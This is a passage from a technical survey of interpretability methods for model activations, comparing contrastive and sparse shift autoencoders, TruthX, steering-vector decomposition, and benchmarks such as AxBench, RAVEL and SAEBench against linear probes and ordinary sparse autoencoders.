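They tried three ways of choosing matched pairs for InfoNCE: the same patch in consecutive frames ("temporal"), the same plus neighbouring patches within a frame ("separate"), and consecutive patches when each frame is read row by row ("raster"). Some versions added a nested reconstruction with a 20% high-level block. A linear probe then predicted which of 174 actions the clip showed:

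| Code | Variance explained | Correlation with next frame | Action accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 activations | – | 0.435 | 17.4% |
| Ordinary SAE | 0.454 | 0.277 | 19.1% |
| Raster | 0.418 | 0.306 | 18.3% |
| Temporal | 0.320 | 0.299 | 20.2% |
| Separate | 0.318 | 0.290 | 20.2% |
| Temporal, nested | 0.334 | 0.360 | 20.4% |
| Temporal, nested, tuned for steadiness | 0.281 | 0.462 | 20.0% |

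A stronger contrastive penalty gives a steadier code but a worse reconstruction. The "separate" version reached the best accuracy, 21.3%, at a high penalty weight. Smoothing an ordinary SAE's latents afterwards cut accuracy to 7–8%. The penalty worsens reconstruction much more here than in the T-SAE. One likely reason is the temperature of 0.1, although the sparsity, penalty weight and data also differ.

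The gains in accuracy are weak evidence of a better dictionary. In a control experiment, Dokme and Vishwanath froze the decoder at random values and trained only the encoder. The probe scored 19.6%, compared with 19.7% for a learned decoder, while the variance explained fell from 0.910 to 0.578 (for codes pooled over each clip). An SAE with a random decoder can therefore be about as useful for classification as one with a learned decoder.

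They also deleted the latents with the largest probe weights. Deleting ten latents reduced accuracy from 20.2% to 10.9% in the temporal version, but only from 19.1% to 18.1% in the ordinary SAE. They conclude that contrastive training concentrates the information about actions in a few latents. But deleting 100 latents from the temporal version left accuracy at 16.1%, higher than after deleting ten, even though deleting more latents can't restore information. The probe's weights partly cancel each other, so these numbers describe one particular probe more than where the information is.

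The benefit also depends on whether matched patches show the same thing. On a second dataset with more camera movement, the temporal version scored 30.5%, better than the ordinary SAE's 28.3% but worse than the raw activations' 33.3%. With VideoMAE, which was trained on video from the start, the penalty barely changed accuracy.

### Pairs that differ in truthfulness

Two designs from 2024 replaced neighbours with pairs that people or a search procedure had sorted by some property. *TruthX* (Zhang, Yu and Feng, 2024) contrasts true and false answers to the same question. It runs a language model on both answers and collects activations for the tokens that occur in both, so that mainly the truth of the answer differs. One encoder maps each activation to a semantic code and another maps it to a truthful code, each with 1,024 dimensions. A decoder combines the two codes to reconstruct the activation.

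Each code has its own contrastive loss. In the truthful space, two activations match only if both come from true answers or both come from false answers. In the semantic space, they match only if they come from the same token in the true and the false answer. Another loss swaps the truthful codes of a pair and trains the decoder to produce the other member's activation. To steer, TruthX takes the difference in means between true and false answers in the truthful space, decodes it into a change in the activation, and adds that change at the ten attention and feed-forward modules where truth is easiest to detect.

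The truthful space is an extreme case of the rotation limit. With only two classes, the loss is lowest when the codes for all true answers point one way and those for all false answers point the opposite way. The 1,024 dimensions then hold a single yes-or-no distinction, along an arbitrary direction that the loss does not determine. The difference between the mean codes of the labeled true and false answers gives that direction.

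On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that many people answer wrongly, TruthX raised the multiple-choice accuracy of Llama 2 7B Chat from 34.6% to 54.2%. Steering the opposite way lowered it to 15.5%. Steering in random directions had almost no effect, and neither did editing in the semantic space. Without the contrastive losses, accuracy stayed at 34.6%, and without the swapping loss it was 45.4%. Across 13 models, the share of free-form answers that were both true and informative rose by about 20 percentage points.

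Zhang and colleagues trained TruthX on other questions from TruthfulQA itself, and its gains on other benchmarks were much smaller. Accuracy rose from 54.9% to 59.6% on Natural Questions, but by only 0.04 points on TriviaQA and by about 0.2 to 1.2 points on three further tests. So the direction probably reflects in large part the popular misconceptions that TruthfulQA collects. The direction transferred well to related models but badly to others. The version trained on Llama 2 Chat raised the score of Vicuna, another descendant of Llama 2, from 36.1% to 49.6%, but it lowered Mistral 7B's from 32.4% to 22.0%, as expected if unrelated models have unrelated coordinates.

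Pan, Fan and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Unified Multimodal Editing with Enhanced Knowledge Collaboration*, reused the split to correct facts in models that handle both images and text. They use the semantic space to select relevant examples and the truthfulness space to find a direction for the correction. Other work questions whether truth is a single, separable property. *TruthFlow* (2025) uses a different correction vector for each question, on the grounds that one vector can't suit them all. *One SPACE to Rule Them All* (2025) reports that factual errors and unfaithfulness to the given context occupy overlapping subspaces, and that reducing one often makes the other worse. Shen, Sun and colleagues found that steering a model towards a distinctive style often makes its answers less truthful, and traced this to attention heads in which the directions for style and truth overlap. TruthX's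 pairs vary in truth and in token meaning, but they don't determine where style is encoded, so it can end up in either space.

### Good and bad continuations in chess

Poupart (2024), in *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents*, looked for the concepts behind a chess engine's plans. For a given position, the engine Leela Chess Zero supplied one continuation with its preferred moves and others with worse moves. The autoencoder's input joined the activation for the starting position to the activation for a later position from one of the continuations. Its latents formed a common block $c$, for what the two continuations share, and a differentiating block $d$. With $+$ for the preferred continuation and $-$ for a worse one, the contrastive loss was

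$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{contrast}} = \lVert c^+ - c^- \rVert_1 + \lVert d^+ \odot d^- \rVert_1 ,$$

where $\odot$ multiplies the two codes latent by latent. The first term makes the common latents equal, and the second penalises any differentiating latent that is active in both continuations.

Unlike InfoNCE, this loss depends on the axes, for the same reason that an SAE's L1 penalty does. Its first term favours codes in which few common latents change between the two continuations. It has no unmatched pairs to prevent collapse, and it would be zero if every latent were zero. Poupart relies on reconstruction losses to prevent this, including an extra one that makes the common block reconstruct the starting position. Another loss trains a probe on the differentiating block to distinguish preferred continuations from worse ones.

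Even so, the latents hardly revealed which continuation was better. A probe's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.537 with the common latents, 0.566 with the differentiating ones and 0.578 with both. (Poupart writes that the common latents did better, but the table shows the opposite.) With equal numbers of good and bad continuations, always answering "good" would score 0.67. The contrastive loss only penalizes a latent for being active on both sides of a pair, so a latent for threats by a rook can fire for the good continuation in one game and for the bad one in the next without penalty.

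Some latents did look meaningful. One seemed to respond to threats by rooks and another to the safety of pieces, though Poupart chose these examples by hand. Others were active on one square, such as a1, whatever stood there, or only in one line of play.

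## Can pairs of texts with unknown differences replace concept labels?

Pairs of texts can fix the axes without concept labels, even if nobody knows which concepts differ within a pair. This works if each pair leaves some concepts unchanged and the training loss favours codes in which few latents change between the two texts.

The idea comes from research on images. *Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (Locatello, Poole and colleagues, 2020) studied pairs of images that share some factors, such as an object's shape and colour, but not all. The 2019 impossibility proof relied on rotating latents together without changing the distribution of images. Pairs make such a rotation visible because, if two images differ only in lighting, one latent changes in the true code but several change in a rotated one. According to *On the Generalization of Learned Structured Representations*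 (2023), earlier methods required knowing which factors had changed, whereas the 2020 method requires only the number of changed factors.

### Subtracting one activation from the other

Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations*, apply the idea to language models. Their example is the pair "pretty pink round matte frame" and "ugly grey round metallic frame". Each text has five concepts, but only three differ: the descriptive adjective, the colour and the texture. If activations are weighted sums of write directions, subtracting one from the other gives

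$$\Delta h = h' - h = \sum_{i \in V} \Delta c_i\, d_i ,$$

where $V$ is the set of concepts that vary within at least some pairs. The shape and the object cancel, and so does the constant offset.

The difference is not always sparser than the activations, though. If a concept is present in 1% of texts, two random texts differ in it about 2% of the time, so they differ in about twice as many rare concepts as either text contains. Subtraction helps when the two texts are similar or come from a narrow dataset in which most things stay the same.

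A Sparse Shift Autoencoder (SSAE) has an affine encoder and decoder, meaning a matrix plus a constant:

$$z = W_{\text{enc}}(\Delta h - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}}, \qquad \widehat{\Delta h} = W_{\text{dec}}\, z + b_{\text{dec}} .$$

There is no ReLU, because a concept can fall as well as rise between two texts. Training minimises the reconstruction error under a limit on the average size of the code:

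$$\min\ \mathbb{E}\,\lVert \Delta h - \widehat{\Delta h} \rVert^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}\,\lVert z \rVert_1 \le \beta .$$

Joshi and colleagues prefer this limit to the usual L1 penalty because one can set $\beta$ directly instead of searching for a penalty weight that gives the right sparsity. They keep the decoder columns at length 1, as is usual for SAEs.

### What the two propositions guarantee

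The theory replaces the L1 limit with a limit on the average number of nonzero latents. It makes these assumptions:

- Activations depend linearly on the concepts.
- The write directions of the varying concepts are linearly independent. There can therefore be no more varying concepts than activation dimensions, but any number of concepts that never change within a pair.
- The concept changes don't all lie in a smaller subspace. For example, colour and texture can't always change in the same proportion.
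- For any two varying concepts, some pairs change one and leave the other alone, and this holds in both directions. This is the diversity condition.
- Changes take continuous values, so that a weighted sum of several changes is almost never exactly zero.

The theorem also assumes that there is one latent for each varying concept and that $\beta$ equals the average number of concepts that actually change.

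The first proposition uses only the first three assumptions, without sparsity. Let the columns of $A$ be the write directions of the varying concepts. The true directions reconstruct every difference perfectly, so every optimal solution must do the same. The decoder's columns must therefore span every column of $A$, and with one latent per concept they can't span anything more. So the decoder matrix must be $AL$ for some invertible $L$, and the latents are $L^{-1}\Delta c$. The earlier rotation argument showed that all these mixtures are possible, and the proposition shows that no other solutions are. This isn't enough for steering, because a column of $AL$ can change every varying concept at once.

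The second proposition adds the sparsity limit and the last two assumptions. Under these conditions, $L$ can only reorder and rescale the concepts. Joshi and colleagues take the proof largely from earlier work by Lachapelle and others. It is based on how often each latent is active. A latent that mixes several concept changes is active whenever any of them is nonzero. Because $L$ is invertible, we can assign each latent a different concept from its own mixture. Each latent is then active at least as often as its assigned concept changes, and the total stays within the limit only if no latent is active more often than its assigned concept changes. Any other concept in the mixture could therefore change only when the assigned concept does. The diversity condition rules this out, so each latent contains a single concept.

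### An example with three concepts

Let $a$, $b$ and $t$ be the changes in the adjective, the colour and the texture. Compare the true code $(a,\ b,\ t)$ with the mixed code $(a+b,\ b,\ t)$. Both allow perfect reconstruction, because

$$a\,d_a + b\,d_b + t\,d_t = (a+b)\,d_a + b\,(d_b - d_a) + t\,d_t .$$

The table counts the active latents for two sets of pairs, each with three equally common kinds of pair:

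| Set | What changes | Active latents, true code | Active latents, mixed code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diverse | adjective, colour | 2 | 2 |
| Diverse | colour, texture | 2 | 3 |
| Diverse | adjective, texture | 2 | 2 |
| Diverse | average | 2 | 2.33 |
| Coupled | adjective, colour | 2 | 2 |
| Coupled | texture | 1 | 1 |
| Coupled | all three | 3 | 3 |
| Coupled | average | 2 | 2 |

In the diverse set, the mixed code exceeds the limit of 2. No pair changes only one concept, yet the theorem still separates all three. In the coupled set, the adjective and the colour always change together, so the two codes are equally sparse and more pairs of the same kind wouldn't distinguish them. Steering with the second column of the mixed code changes the colour and moves the adjective in the opposite direction. Texture still gets its own latent, because a latent that mixed it with either of the other concepts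 would be active in every pair.

The assumption about continuous values may look like a technicality, but the result depends on it. Suppose that every change in the diverse set is exactly $+1$ or $-1$, with all combinations of signs equally common. The code

$$(a+b+t,\ \ a+b-t,\ \ a-b+t)$$

then has only 1.5 active latents on average, because its sums often cancel, so it is sparser than the true code. Each of its decoder columns changes two concepts at once. Many concepts that people care about are yes-or-no properties, and the theorem doesn't cover them if a change always has the same size.

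The L1 limit used in training also differs from a count. With the same $\pm 1$ changes and write directions at right angles, the average L1 norm of the changes is 2 along the true axes but 1.96 along $(1,1,1)$, $(1,-1,0)$ and $(1,1,-2)$, scaled to length 1. The true axes do give the lowest average if the changes are instead independent and normally distributed with equal variance.

### Experiments with Gemma and Pythia

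Joshi and colleagues first tested SSAEs on artificial data with continuous changes and known concepts. They measured how well the latents matched the concepts with the mean correlation coefficient (MCC), which pairs latents with concepts one to one and averages the absolute correlations under the best pairing. SSAEs scored 0.999 with three or four concepts and 0.993 with ten, of which up to seven changed at once. An affine autoencoder without the sparsity limit scored 0.87 with three concepts, 0.84 with four and 0.77 with ten.

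For language models, they used final-layer activations from Gemma 2 2B and Pythia-70M. Four datasets consist of word pairs, with only about 100–200 samples each. The pairs differ in language (English and French), in gender ("king" and "queen"), in one or both of these, or in one of two language changes (English–French and English–German). The other four use existing collections on truthfulness, sycophancy, refusal and gender in professional biographies. These are the MCC scores for Gemma:

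| Dataset | SSAE | Best SAE | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Gender | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| Language and gender | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| Two language changes | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.77 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Sycophancy | 0.71 | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| Refusal | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.90 |
| Biographies | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.97 |

The SSAE did better than all four SAEs on every dataset, but the only large gap was for the two language changes, which Joshi and colleagues treat as correlated concepts. That gap didn't appear on Pythia, where the SSAE beat the best SAE by about 0.01 on all four word datasets, well within the variation between runs, and scored lower than every SAE on sycophancy. The claim that SSAEs are consistently better is therefore too strong.

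The language, gender and TruthfulQA datasets also don't test disentanglement, because only one concept varies in each. The difference in means should give a good write direction in these cases, but Joshi and colleagues don't list it among their baselines.

They measured steering by the cosine similarity between a decoder column and the activation difference for new pairs that differ in one concept. SSAEs did better here too, mostly on the two datasets with two concepts. An English-to-French direction learned from words for occupations also worked on words for household objects, whereas SAE directions transferred no better than simple baselines.

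In another test, they added a decoder column for gender to Gemma's last layer while it continued sentences about stereotypically male jobs. At a strength of 1, most continuations used female pronouns, while a large public SAE needed stronger steering. However, a vector added at the last layer acts almost directly on the next token's scores, so this mainly shows that the column promotes words such as "she" and "her". Some outputs suggest this too, such as a continuation of "The physicist worked late in the laboratory to" that began, ungrammatically, with "her latest scientific breakthrough".

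Another problem is that the theorem assumes one latent per varying concept, and nobody knows how many concepts vary in real text. The main language-model experiments therefore used as many latents as activation dimensions. In a separate comparison on the word datasets, MCC was 0.99 with the right number of latents and 0.70–0.76 with more. Steering nevertheless improved with more latents, which Joshi and colleagues take as a sign that MCC alone is not enough to compare models. Steering may have improved because a larger set of columns is more likely to include one close to the target.

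The suggestion that suitable pairs are easy to obtain is also untested. Joshi and colleagues propose pairing sentences from Wikipedia, or any two prompts from a dataset, but their experiments use pairs that people built to differ in particular ways. Those pairs contained a good deal of supervision, even though the autoencoder never received a concept label. Random Wikipedia sentences could differ in more concepts than the activation has dimensions, which would break the assumption of independent write directions.

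### Using changes in the model's behaviour

*Causal Differentiating Concepts* (Goyal, Daumé and colleagues, 2025) uses the model's behaviour to decide which inputs to compare. Suppose a model predicts whether the person in a short biography earns a six-figure salary. It usually answers yes for lawyers and no for painters, and it answers yes more often for male accountants than for female ones. This gives four classes of behaviour: high-income jobs, medium-income men, medium-income women, and low-income jobs. Moving a biography from the second class to the third requires changing only the person's gender.

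The key assumption is that every concept plays this role for some pair of classes: changing it is necessary to get from one class to the other and, for some inputs, sufficient. An encoder compresses the activation into a few latents, and a prediction loss makes them predict the class through a log-linear layer. By itself, this recovers the concepts only up to an affine transformation. A second loss fixes the axes. For each pair of classes $k$ and $l$, it learns a shift $\delta_{kl}$ with a single nonzero entry and minimises

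$$\min_{i,j}\ \lVert z_j^{(l)} - z_i^{(k)} - \delta_{kl} \rVert^2 ,$$

where $z_i^{(k)}$ is the code of the $i$-th sampled input from class $k$. Most inputs from the two classes can differ in many ways, since the loss only looks for one pair that differs along a single latent. Unlike InfoNCE, it depends on the choice of axes within the code. Goyal and colleagues prove that the two losses together recover the concepts up to order and scale if the assumptions hold.

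They tested this on real biographies with simulated answers. With activations from Llama 3.1 8B, their method had a disentanglement score $D$ of 0.86 and an informativeness score of 0.98. An encoder trained to reconstruct activations and predict the class scored 0.05 and 0.84, respectively. Even when they used the labels to pick the best SAE latent for each of the two concepts, $D$ reached only 0.76.

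The comparison with reconstruction and prediction is good evidence that the extra loss fixes the axes. It's less clear that the method works without concept labels, because the researchers generated the behaviour from gender and occupation, so two of the four classes differ only in gender. They also applied the method to real refusals by Llama, with three classes based on the probability of refusing. They interpret the two latents as harmfulness and topic, but there are no true concepts to check this against.

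### Activations as log-probabilities

Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Component Analysis*, ask what number a concept's latent ought to hold. They treat concepts as hidden variables with a limited set of values, such as past and present for tense, and derive an approximate formula for a model trained to predict the next token:

$$h \approx A\,\big[\log p(\text{value} \mid \text{text})\big] + b .$$

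The brackets contain one entry for each possible value of each concept. Each value has its own latent, so even a yes-or-no concept has two. The formula relies on three conditions. The output vectors of the tokens must be varied enough to span the activation space, the text must almost determine the concepts, and the probable concepts must change little with the next token.

A concept value that is certainly present has a log-probability of 0, and one with a probability of 0.001 has −6.9. An ordinary L1 penalty pushes values towards 0, so it would favour codes in which everything is present. Liu and colleagues therefore apply the sparsity penalty to the output of a function that behaves like an exponential for negative numbers, and they use normalisation in the encoder instead of ReLU.

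Liu and colleagues trained their autoencoders on 200 million tokens and compared the latents with supervised estimates for 27 concepts, based on word pairs that differ in one concept. The best version had an average correlation of about 0.70–0.80 across five models from three families, compared with 0.60–0.70 for the SAEs. On 113 classification datasets with few training examples, it often did better than the SAEs, but the difference was not statistically significant. The formula describes what activations contain but doesn't prove that training finds it. For that, they rely on the theory of sparse dictionaries, and they acknowledge that its conditions often fail in practice.

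If their formula is right, it is also a problem for SSAEs. A concept value that is absent from both texts might have a probability of 0.001 in one and 0.0001 in the other. Its log-probability then differs by 2.3, more than the 0.68 for a concept whose probability goes from 0.5 to 0.99. A person would say that the two texts agree on the first concept, but subtracting the activations would not cancel it, so the difference might not be sparse at all.

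### Taking a steering vector apart

A difference in means is also an average of many differences, and these may involve separate concepts. Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Steering Vectors*, use this in a method called Steering Vector Dissection. They start with two sets of texts, such as answers to biomedical questions and answers to general instructions. For each token activation from the first set, they find the most similar one in a batch from the second and subtract it. The aim is to cancel what the tokens themselves have in common and keep the difference in context. (An activation from the second set can be used several times, so the average of these differences isn't exactly the difference in means.)

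They then train a small SAE on the differences, with 16 latents, four of them active on average. The decoder has no constant term, so each reconstructed difference is a sum of decoder columns with nonnegative weights. For the biomedical texts and one layer of Qwen2.5-7B, the columns that remained after filtering concerned cell signalling, medical treatment, research studies and diseases.

To measure consistency, they steered the model on 128 instructions and had a language model name the most prominent concept that each intervention added. They computed the average similarity of these names. The SAE's columns were more consistent than the difference in means in seven of eight comparisons. In the biomedical comparisons, the average similarity was 0.33–0.46 for the columns and 0.14–0.21 for the difference in means.

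Hiramatsu and colleagues applied the filtering to randomly chosen pair differences and showed that it accounts for some of this improvement. They also replaced the SAE with singular value decomposition, which is like PCA without subtracting the average first. Its directions were more consistent than the SAE's in five of the eight comparisons. These directions have to be at right angles, so it would be surprising if they matched the true concepts. A high consistency score is therefore weak evidence that a method has found the true concepts. The SAE's one advantage was that adding latents produced finer concepts, which singular value decomposition didn't do.

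This method has no identifiability theorem, and Hiramatsu and colleagues say that their decomposition isn't unique. It depends on the random seed, the sample and the number of latents, though the concepts were broadly similar across seeds. Hiramatsu and colleagues also say they don't use "disentanglement" in the strict sense.

### Finding names for the latents

Even if every assumption of the SSAE theorem holds, the latents have an arbitrary order, arbitrary signs and no names. Joshi and colleagues suggest identifying them by adding each decoder column to the activations in turn and reading the model's output. With one latent per dimension of Gemma 2 2B, that would mean testing 2,304 columns, each in two directions. In their test on biographies, they instead used gender labels to find the column that correlated best with gender.

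This still requires much less labelling than a code that is correct only up to a linear map would need. For such a code, one would have to learn the matrix $L^{-1}$, which requires, for every concept, pairs known to differ only in that concept. With an axis-aligned code, a few labelled examples can be enough to pick out the right latent.

Hiramatsu and colleagues automated the naming. A language model compared steered and unsteered answers to ten instructions and proposed a name for each of the 16 columns. Another model scored how well each name fitted new steered answers, and a panel of language models removed duplicates and columns that had little to do with the dataset. This left between two and seven columns each time. One of the remaining columns from Llama 3.1 8B was named "Frequent use of the word 'patients'". The name may well be accurate, but probably nobody would have reserved a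 latent for that concept.

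## How do constrained latents compare with probes and plain autoencoders?

A linear probe usually detects a known concept at least as accurately as the latents of a plain sparse autoencoder (SAE), and it takes much less compute to train. Changing a concept without side effects is harder, and the ranking of methods depends on how one measures the side effects. Probes can't find concepts that nobody has named, because training a probe requires labels. Most of the large comparisons cover only probes, mean differences and plain SAEs, so it is less certain how constrained latents compare.

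### Detecting a known concept

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline ran on the front page, whether a tweet is happy and whether an athlete plays basketball. They took the activation of Gemma 2 9B at the last token of each text, encoded it with a public SAE and used $k$-sparse probing with 16 or 128 latents. As baselines, they trained five kinds of classifier directly on the activations, from logistic regression to small neural networks.

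Kantamneni and colleagues chose one method for each task by its performance on validation data, with and without SAE probes among the options, and then measured its AUROC on test data. This avoids the inflated scores that come from picking the best of many SAE probes by their test results. With plenty of balanced data, they selected an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and including SAE probes slightly lowered the average test AUROC. This can happen because every extra option is another chance for a method to do well on the validation data by luck.

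Kantamneni and colleagues found that, on average, SAE probes gave no meaningful improvement at any level of data scarcity, class imbalance or label noise they tested. They varied the number of training examples from 2 to 1,024, the share of positive examples from 5% to 95%, and the share of wrong labels from 0 to 50%. They tested these conditions because SAEs should have a better chance when data are poor. If an SAE has already separated the concepts, the classifier only has to find the few latents that matter, which should take fewer examples.

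They also changed the test texts in eight tasks, for example by translating them or by replacing historical figures with cartoon characters. SAE probes often coped worse with these changes than logistic regression on the activations did. Irrelevant latents were part of the reason. For detecting the phrase "living room", the top eight latents included one for mentions of living rooms and one for objects related to scientific experiments. Keeping only the most relevant latent raised AUROC by 0.024 on this task and by 0.052 on another. (On a third task, recognising politicians, the paper reports an increase of 0.077 but concludes that the task needs all eight latents, so this was presumably a decrease.)

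SAE latents are still far better detectors than the raw coordinates of the residual stream. In SAEBench, Karvonen and colleagues found that probes restricted to the same number of raw coordinates had an accuracy of 0.65, and every SAE clearly beat them. But those coordinates are arbitrary, so they are a weak baseline.

In *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), SAEs were not competitive at detecting concepts, while the difference in means was among the best methods. The setup appears to favor SAEs, because the concepts came from the descriptions of latents in Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs, so each concept already had a latent that was supposed to represent it. The benchmark sampled 500 concepts for each of four layers, two in Gemma 2 2B and two in Gemma 2 9B. The competing methods had 144 synthetic training examples per concept, half of which contained the concept.

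This result is harder to interpret than the one from the 113 tasks. A language model wrote the descriptions of the latents, and if a description is wrong, the latent fails because it is tested on a concept it never represented. In addition, GPT-4o mini wrote the texts that contain the concept, while the Gemma model under study wrote the ordinary texts that don't. A detector trained on these examples can partly learn to tell the two models' writing apart, which a latent for the concept would not be expected to do. The test set includes some harder negatives that GPT-4o mini also wrote, and telling the models apart doesn't help on those, but it could still account for some of the supervised methods' lead.

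Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, on Google DeepMind's interpretability team, reported a similar result in 2025 on a more practical task. The task was to detect harmful intent in users' requests, including requests unlike those in the training data, and SAEs did worse than linear probes. Partly because of this, the team made basic research on SAEs a lower priority for the time being. Kantamneni and colleagues were a little more hopeful in the post *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, which discusses their own study. They consider it reasonable to work on more ambitious versions of SAEs, as long as nobody concludes that the current ones are great.

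More recent results on images are similar. *SWORDBENCH* (Zaigrajew, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 ways of finding a vector for a concept. On 39 facial attributes, logistic regression on the activations of the image model DINOv2 had an average AUROC of 0.88, while logistic regression on SAE latents, with its weights converted back into a single vector, averaged 0.84. Two nonlinear classifiers also averaged 0.88, so nonlinearity added little.

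### Why a probe is hard to beat

Peng and colleagues point out that an SAE's reconstruction contains less information than the original activation. This can't be the whole explanation, since a code with less information can still be easier for a simple classifier to use, which was the original hope. Another reason is that a probe can use every signal that correlates with its label, while a latent that carries one concept has to exclude all the others.

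The example with write directions $(1,\ 0)$ and $(0.6,\ 0.8)$ shows how much this can matter. Let both concepts have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.5, and add independent noise with variance 1 to each coordinate of the activation. The best linear estimate of $c_1$ now uses a multiple of approximately $(1,\ 0.02)$ instead of the exact read direction $(1,\ -0.75)$. It responds to the second concept about 0.62 times as strongly as to the first, and this makes it more accurate, because a high $c_2$ is evidence of a high $c_1$. The table gives the share of the variation in $c_1$ that each vector explains, including when the correlation later changes:

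| Vector | Correlation 0.5 | Correlation 0 | Correlation −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe fitted at a correlation of 0.5 | 57% | 42% | 27% |
| Exact read direction | 39% | 39% | 39% |

The exact read direction is unaffected by the second concept, but the weight of −0.75 that cancels this concept also adds noise. So a perfectly aligned latent can be a worse detector than a probe, and in this example it outperforms the probe only after the correlation reverses.

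Aligned latents should therefore do best when conditions change, but plain SAEs still did worse than probes in those tests. Either their latents aren't aligned in this sense, or the changes in the texts affected the latents themselves. There is little evidence on constrained latents. A concept slot with a label loss is a logistic-regression probe that also has to help with reconstruction, so there is little reason to expect it to beat an ordinary probe on the same labels. AlignSAE's slots and a linear probe both identified relations almost perfectly. Joshi and colleagues' Sparse Shift Autoencoder matched concepts better than a probe did on all four sets of word pairs, but worse on all four sets of longer texts.

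Using correlated signals is harmless if the goal is only to detect a concept, but it is a problem when people treat a probe's success as evidence of what a network relies on, as auditors often do. *ICON decomposition* (Rane, Simnacher and colleagues, 2026) trained a skin-cancer classifier on images without a particular microscope artifact, so the classifier can't have learned to use the artifact as a sign of cancer. The artifact was then added to the audit images, increasingly often to those with melanoma. As the correlation between the artifact and melanoma rose from 0.30 to 0.94, the artifact's share of the total importance that linear probes assigned to 18 concepts and diagnoses rose to as much as 12%.

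Their own method divides the variation in a layer's activations among all the concepts at once and assigns any shared part to the strongest contributor. It attributed less than 1% of the variation in the last two layers to the artifact. In simulations where the true importances were known, raising an irrelevant concept's correlation with a relevant one from zero to 0.6 multiplied its importance by 8–12 with a linear probe and by at most 1.2 with the new method. However, if a network uses both of two correlated concepts, assigning their shared variation to the stronger one may give the weaker one too little credit.

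### Changing a concept with the wrong vector

A vector that detects a concept well can do a lot of damage when someone adds it to an activation. Take the read directions $r_1 = (1,\ -0.75)$ and $r_2 = (0,\ 1.25)$ from the same example. Adding $r_1$ to any activation changes the two concepts by

$$\Delta c_1 = r_1 \cdot r_1 = 1.56, \qquad \Delta c_2 = r_2 \cdot r_1 = -0.94 .$$

So the first concept rises by 1.56 and the second falls by 0.94. A smaller dose doesn't help. Adding $0.64\,r_1$ raises the first concept by exactly 1 but still lowers the second by 0.6. Adding the write direction $d_1 = (1,\ 0)$ gives

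$$\Delta c_1 = r_1 \cdot d_1 = 1, \qquad \Delta c_2 = r_2 \cdot d_1 = 0 ,$$

which changes the first concept alone. (The noisy probe above, $(1,\ 0.02)$, happens to lie close to this write direction. That is an accident of the numbers, since with less noise it would move toward $r_1$.)

The difference in means errs the other way here. When the two concepts are positively correlated, it raises the second along with the first.

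AxBench also tests steering. Another language model gives each steered answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for whether it contains the concept, responds to the instruction and is fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so an answer rated 0 on any of them gets 0 overall. Asking for the concept in the prompt worked best, followed by fine-tuning. SAEs did worse than the difference in means.

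The only method based on activations that came close to prompting and fine-tuning was ReFT-r1, a new method from Wu and colleagues. It learns a single vector $w$ for both detecting a concept and steering toward it. The dot product with $w$ measures the concept, and the average of the largest measurements in the text sets how much of $w$ to add to every activation. Training makes the steered model more likely to produce texts with the concept. ReFT-r1 is in effect one concept slot without an autoencoder, and its result suggests that training a vector on the model's output matters more for steering than reconstruction does.

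The poor result for SAEs seems to come largely from the choice of latents. In *Steering LLMs?*, latents selected and named with labelled data did almost as well on AxBench as LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small number of extra weights. Very sparse codes were also not crucial. But needing labels to find a good latent removes much of a plain SAE's advantage for known concepts. G-SAE, which uses the labels during training, matched or beat the difference in means.

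### Side effects on other concepts

AxBench would notice if steering made an answer irrelevant or garbled, but not if it changed some other fact. RAVEL tests exactly this. The table shows how Huang and colleagues ranked methods in 2024 on Llama 2 7B. The score is the average of Cause and Isolation, in percent:

| Method | Training signal | New entities | New prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacing the whole activation | none | 40.5 | 39.5 |
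| PCA | labels, to choose the axes | 39.5 | 39.1 |
| SAE | labels, to choose the latents | 48.6 | 46.8 |
| Adversarial linear probe | labels | 48.8 | 50.9 |
| Mask over coordinates | interventions | 52.2 | 49.8 |
| The same, with an isolation loss | interventions | 53.7 | 53.9 |
| Distributed alignment search (DAS) | interventions | 56.5 | 57.3 |
| The same, with an isolation loss | interventions | 60.1 | 65.6 |

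The "adversarial" probe looks for a subspace whose removal makes it as hard as possible for a classifier to predict the attribute. DAS learns a subspace by copying the activation values within it from one prompt to another and adjusting the subspace until the answer changes as it should. The isolation loss also trains DAS to keep answers about other attributes unchanged.

No intervention scores about 50, so the SAE and the probe did no better than that, at least on this average. The methods at the bottom of the table had the advantage of being trained on what the test measures, though the test's entities or prompts were not in their training data.

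The best method used around 160 of the activation's 4,096 dimensions (4%) for each attribute rather than a single direction, which is unsurprising for an attribute such as "country" that has many possible values. It failed to separate country from language and latitude from longitude, although it could separate language from continent. The other supervised methods struggled with the same pairs, so the entanglement may be in the model. Separation improved with depth, with Isolation for "country" rising from 0.5 at layer 8 to 0.8 at layer 16.

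By 2025, SAEs had become varied enough that Karvonen and colleagues trained over 200 of them, covering seven designs, for SAEBench. At the usual levels of sparsity, the Matryoshka SAE was best on five of the eight tests, including RAVEL and the tests that delete latents. Its reconstructions were slightly worse than those of the best designs, so the nested reconstruction loss improved separation without any labels but reduced accuracy somewhat.

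Larger dictionaries made this difference bigger. As the number of latents rose from about 4,000 to 65,000, most designs got better at reconstruction but worse at removing an unwanted concept when the test deleted a fixed number of latents. The Matryoshka SAE generally improved. Karvonen and colleagues suspect that the other designs split concepts into ever finer pieces. But on the much smaller Pythia-160M, the Matryoshka SAE's advantage on this test disappeared. RAVEL scores were highest with more than 400 active latents, far more than people normally use, although one would expect fewer active latents to score better if sparsity were what separates attributes.

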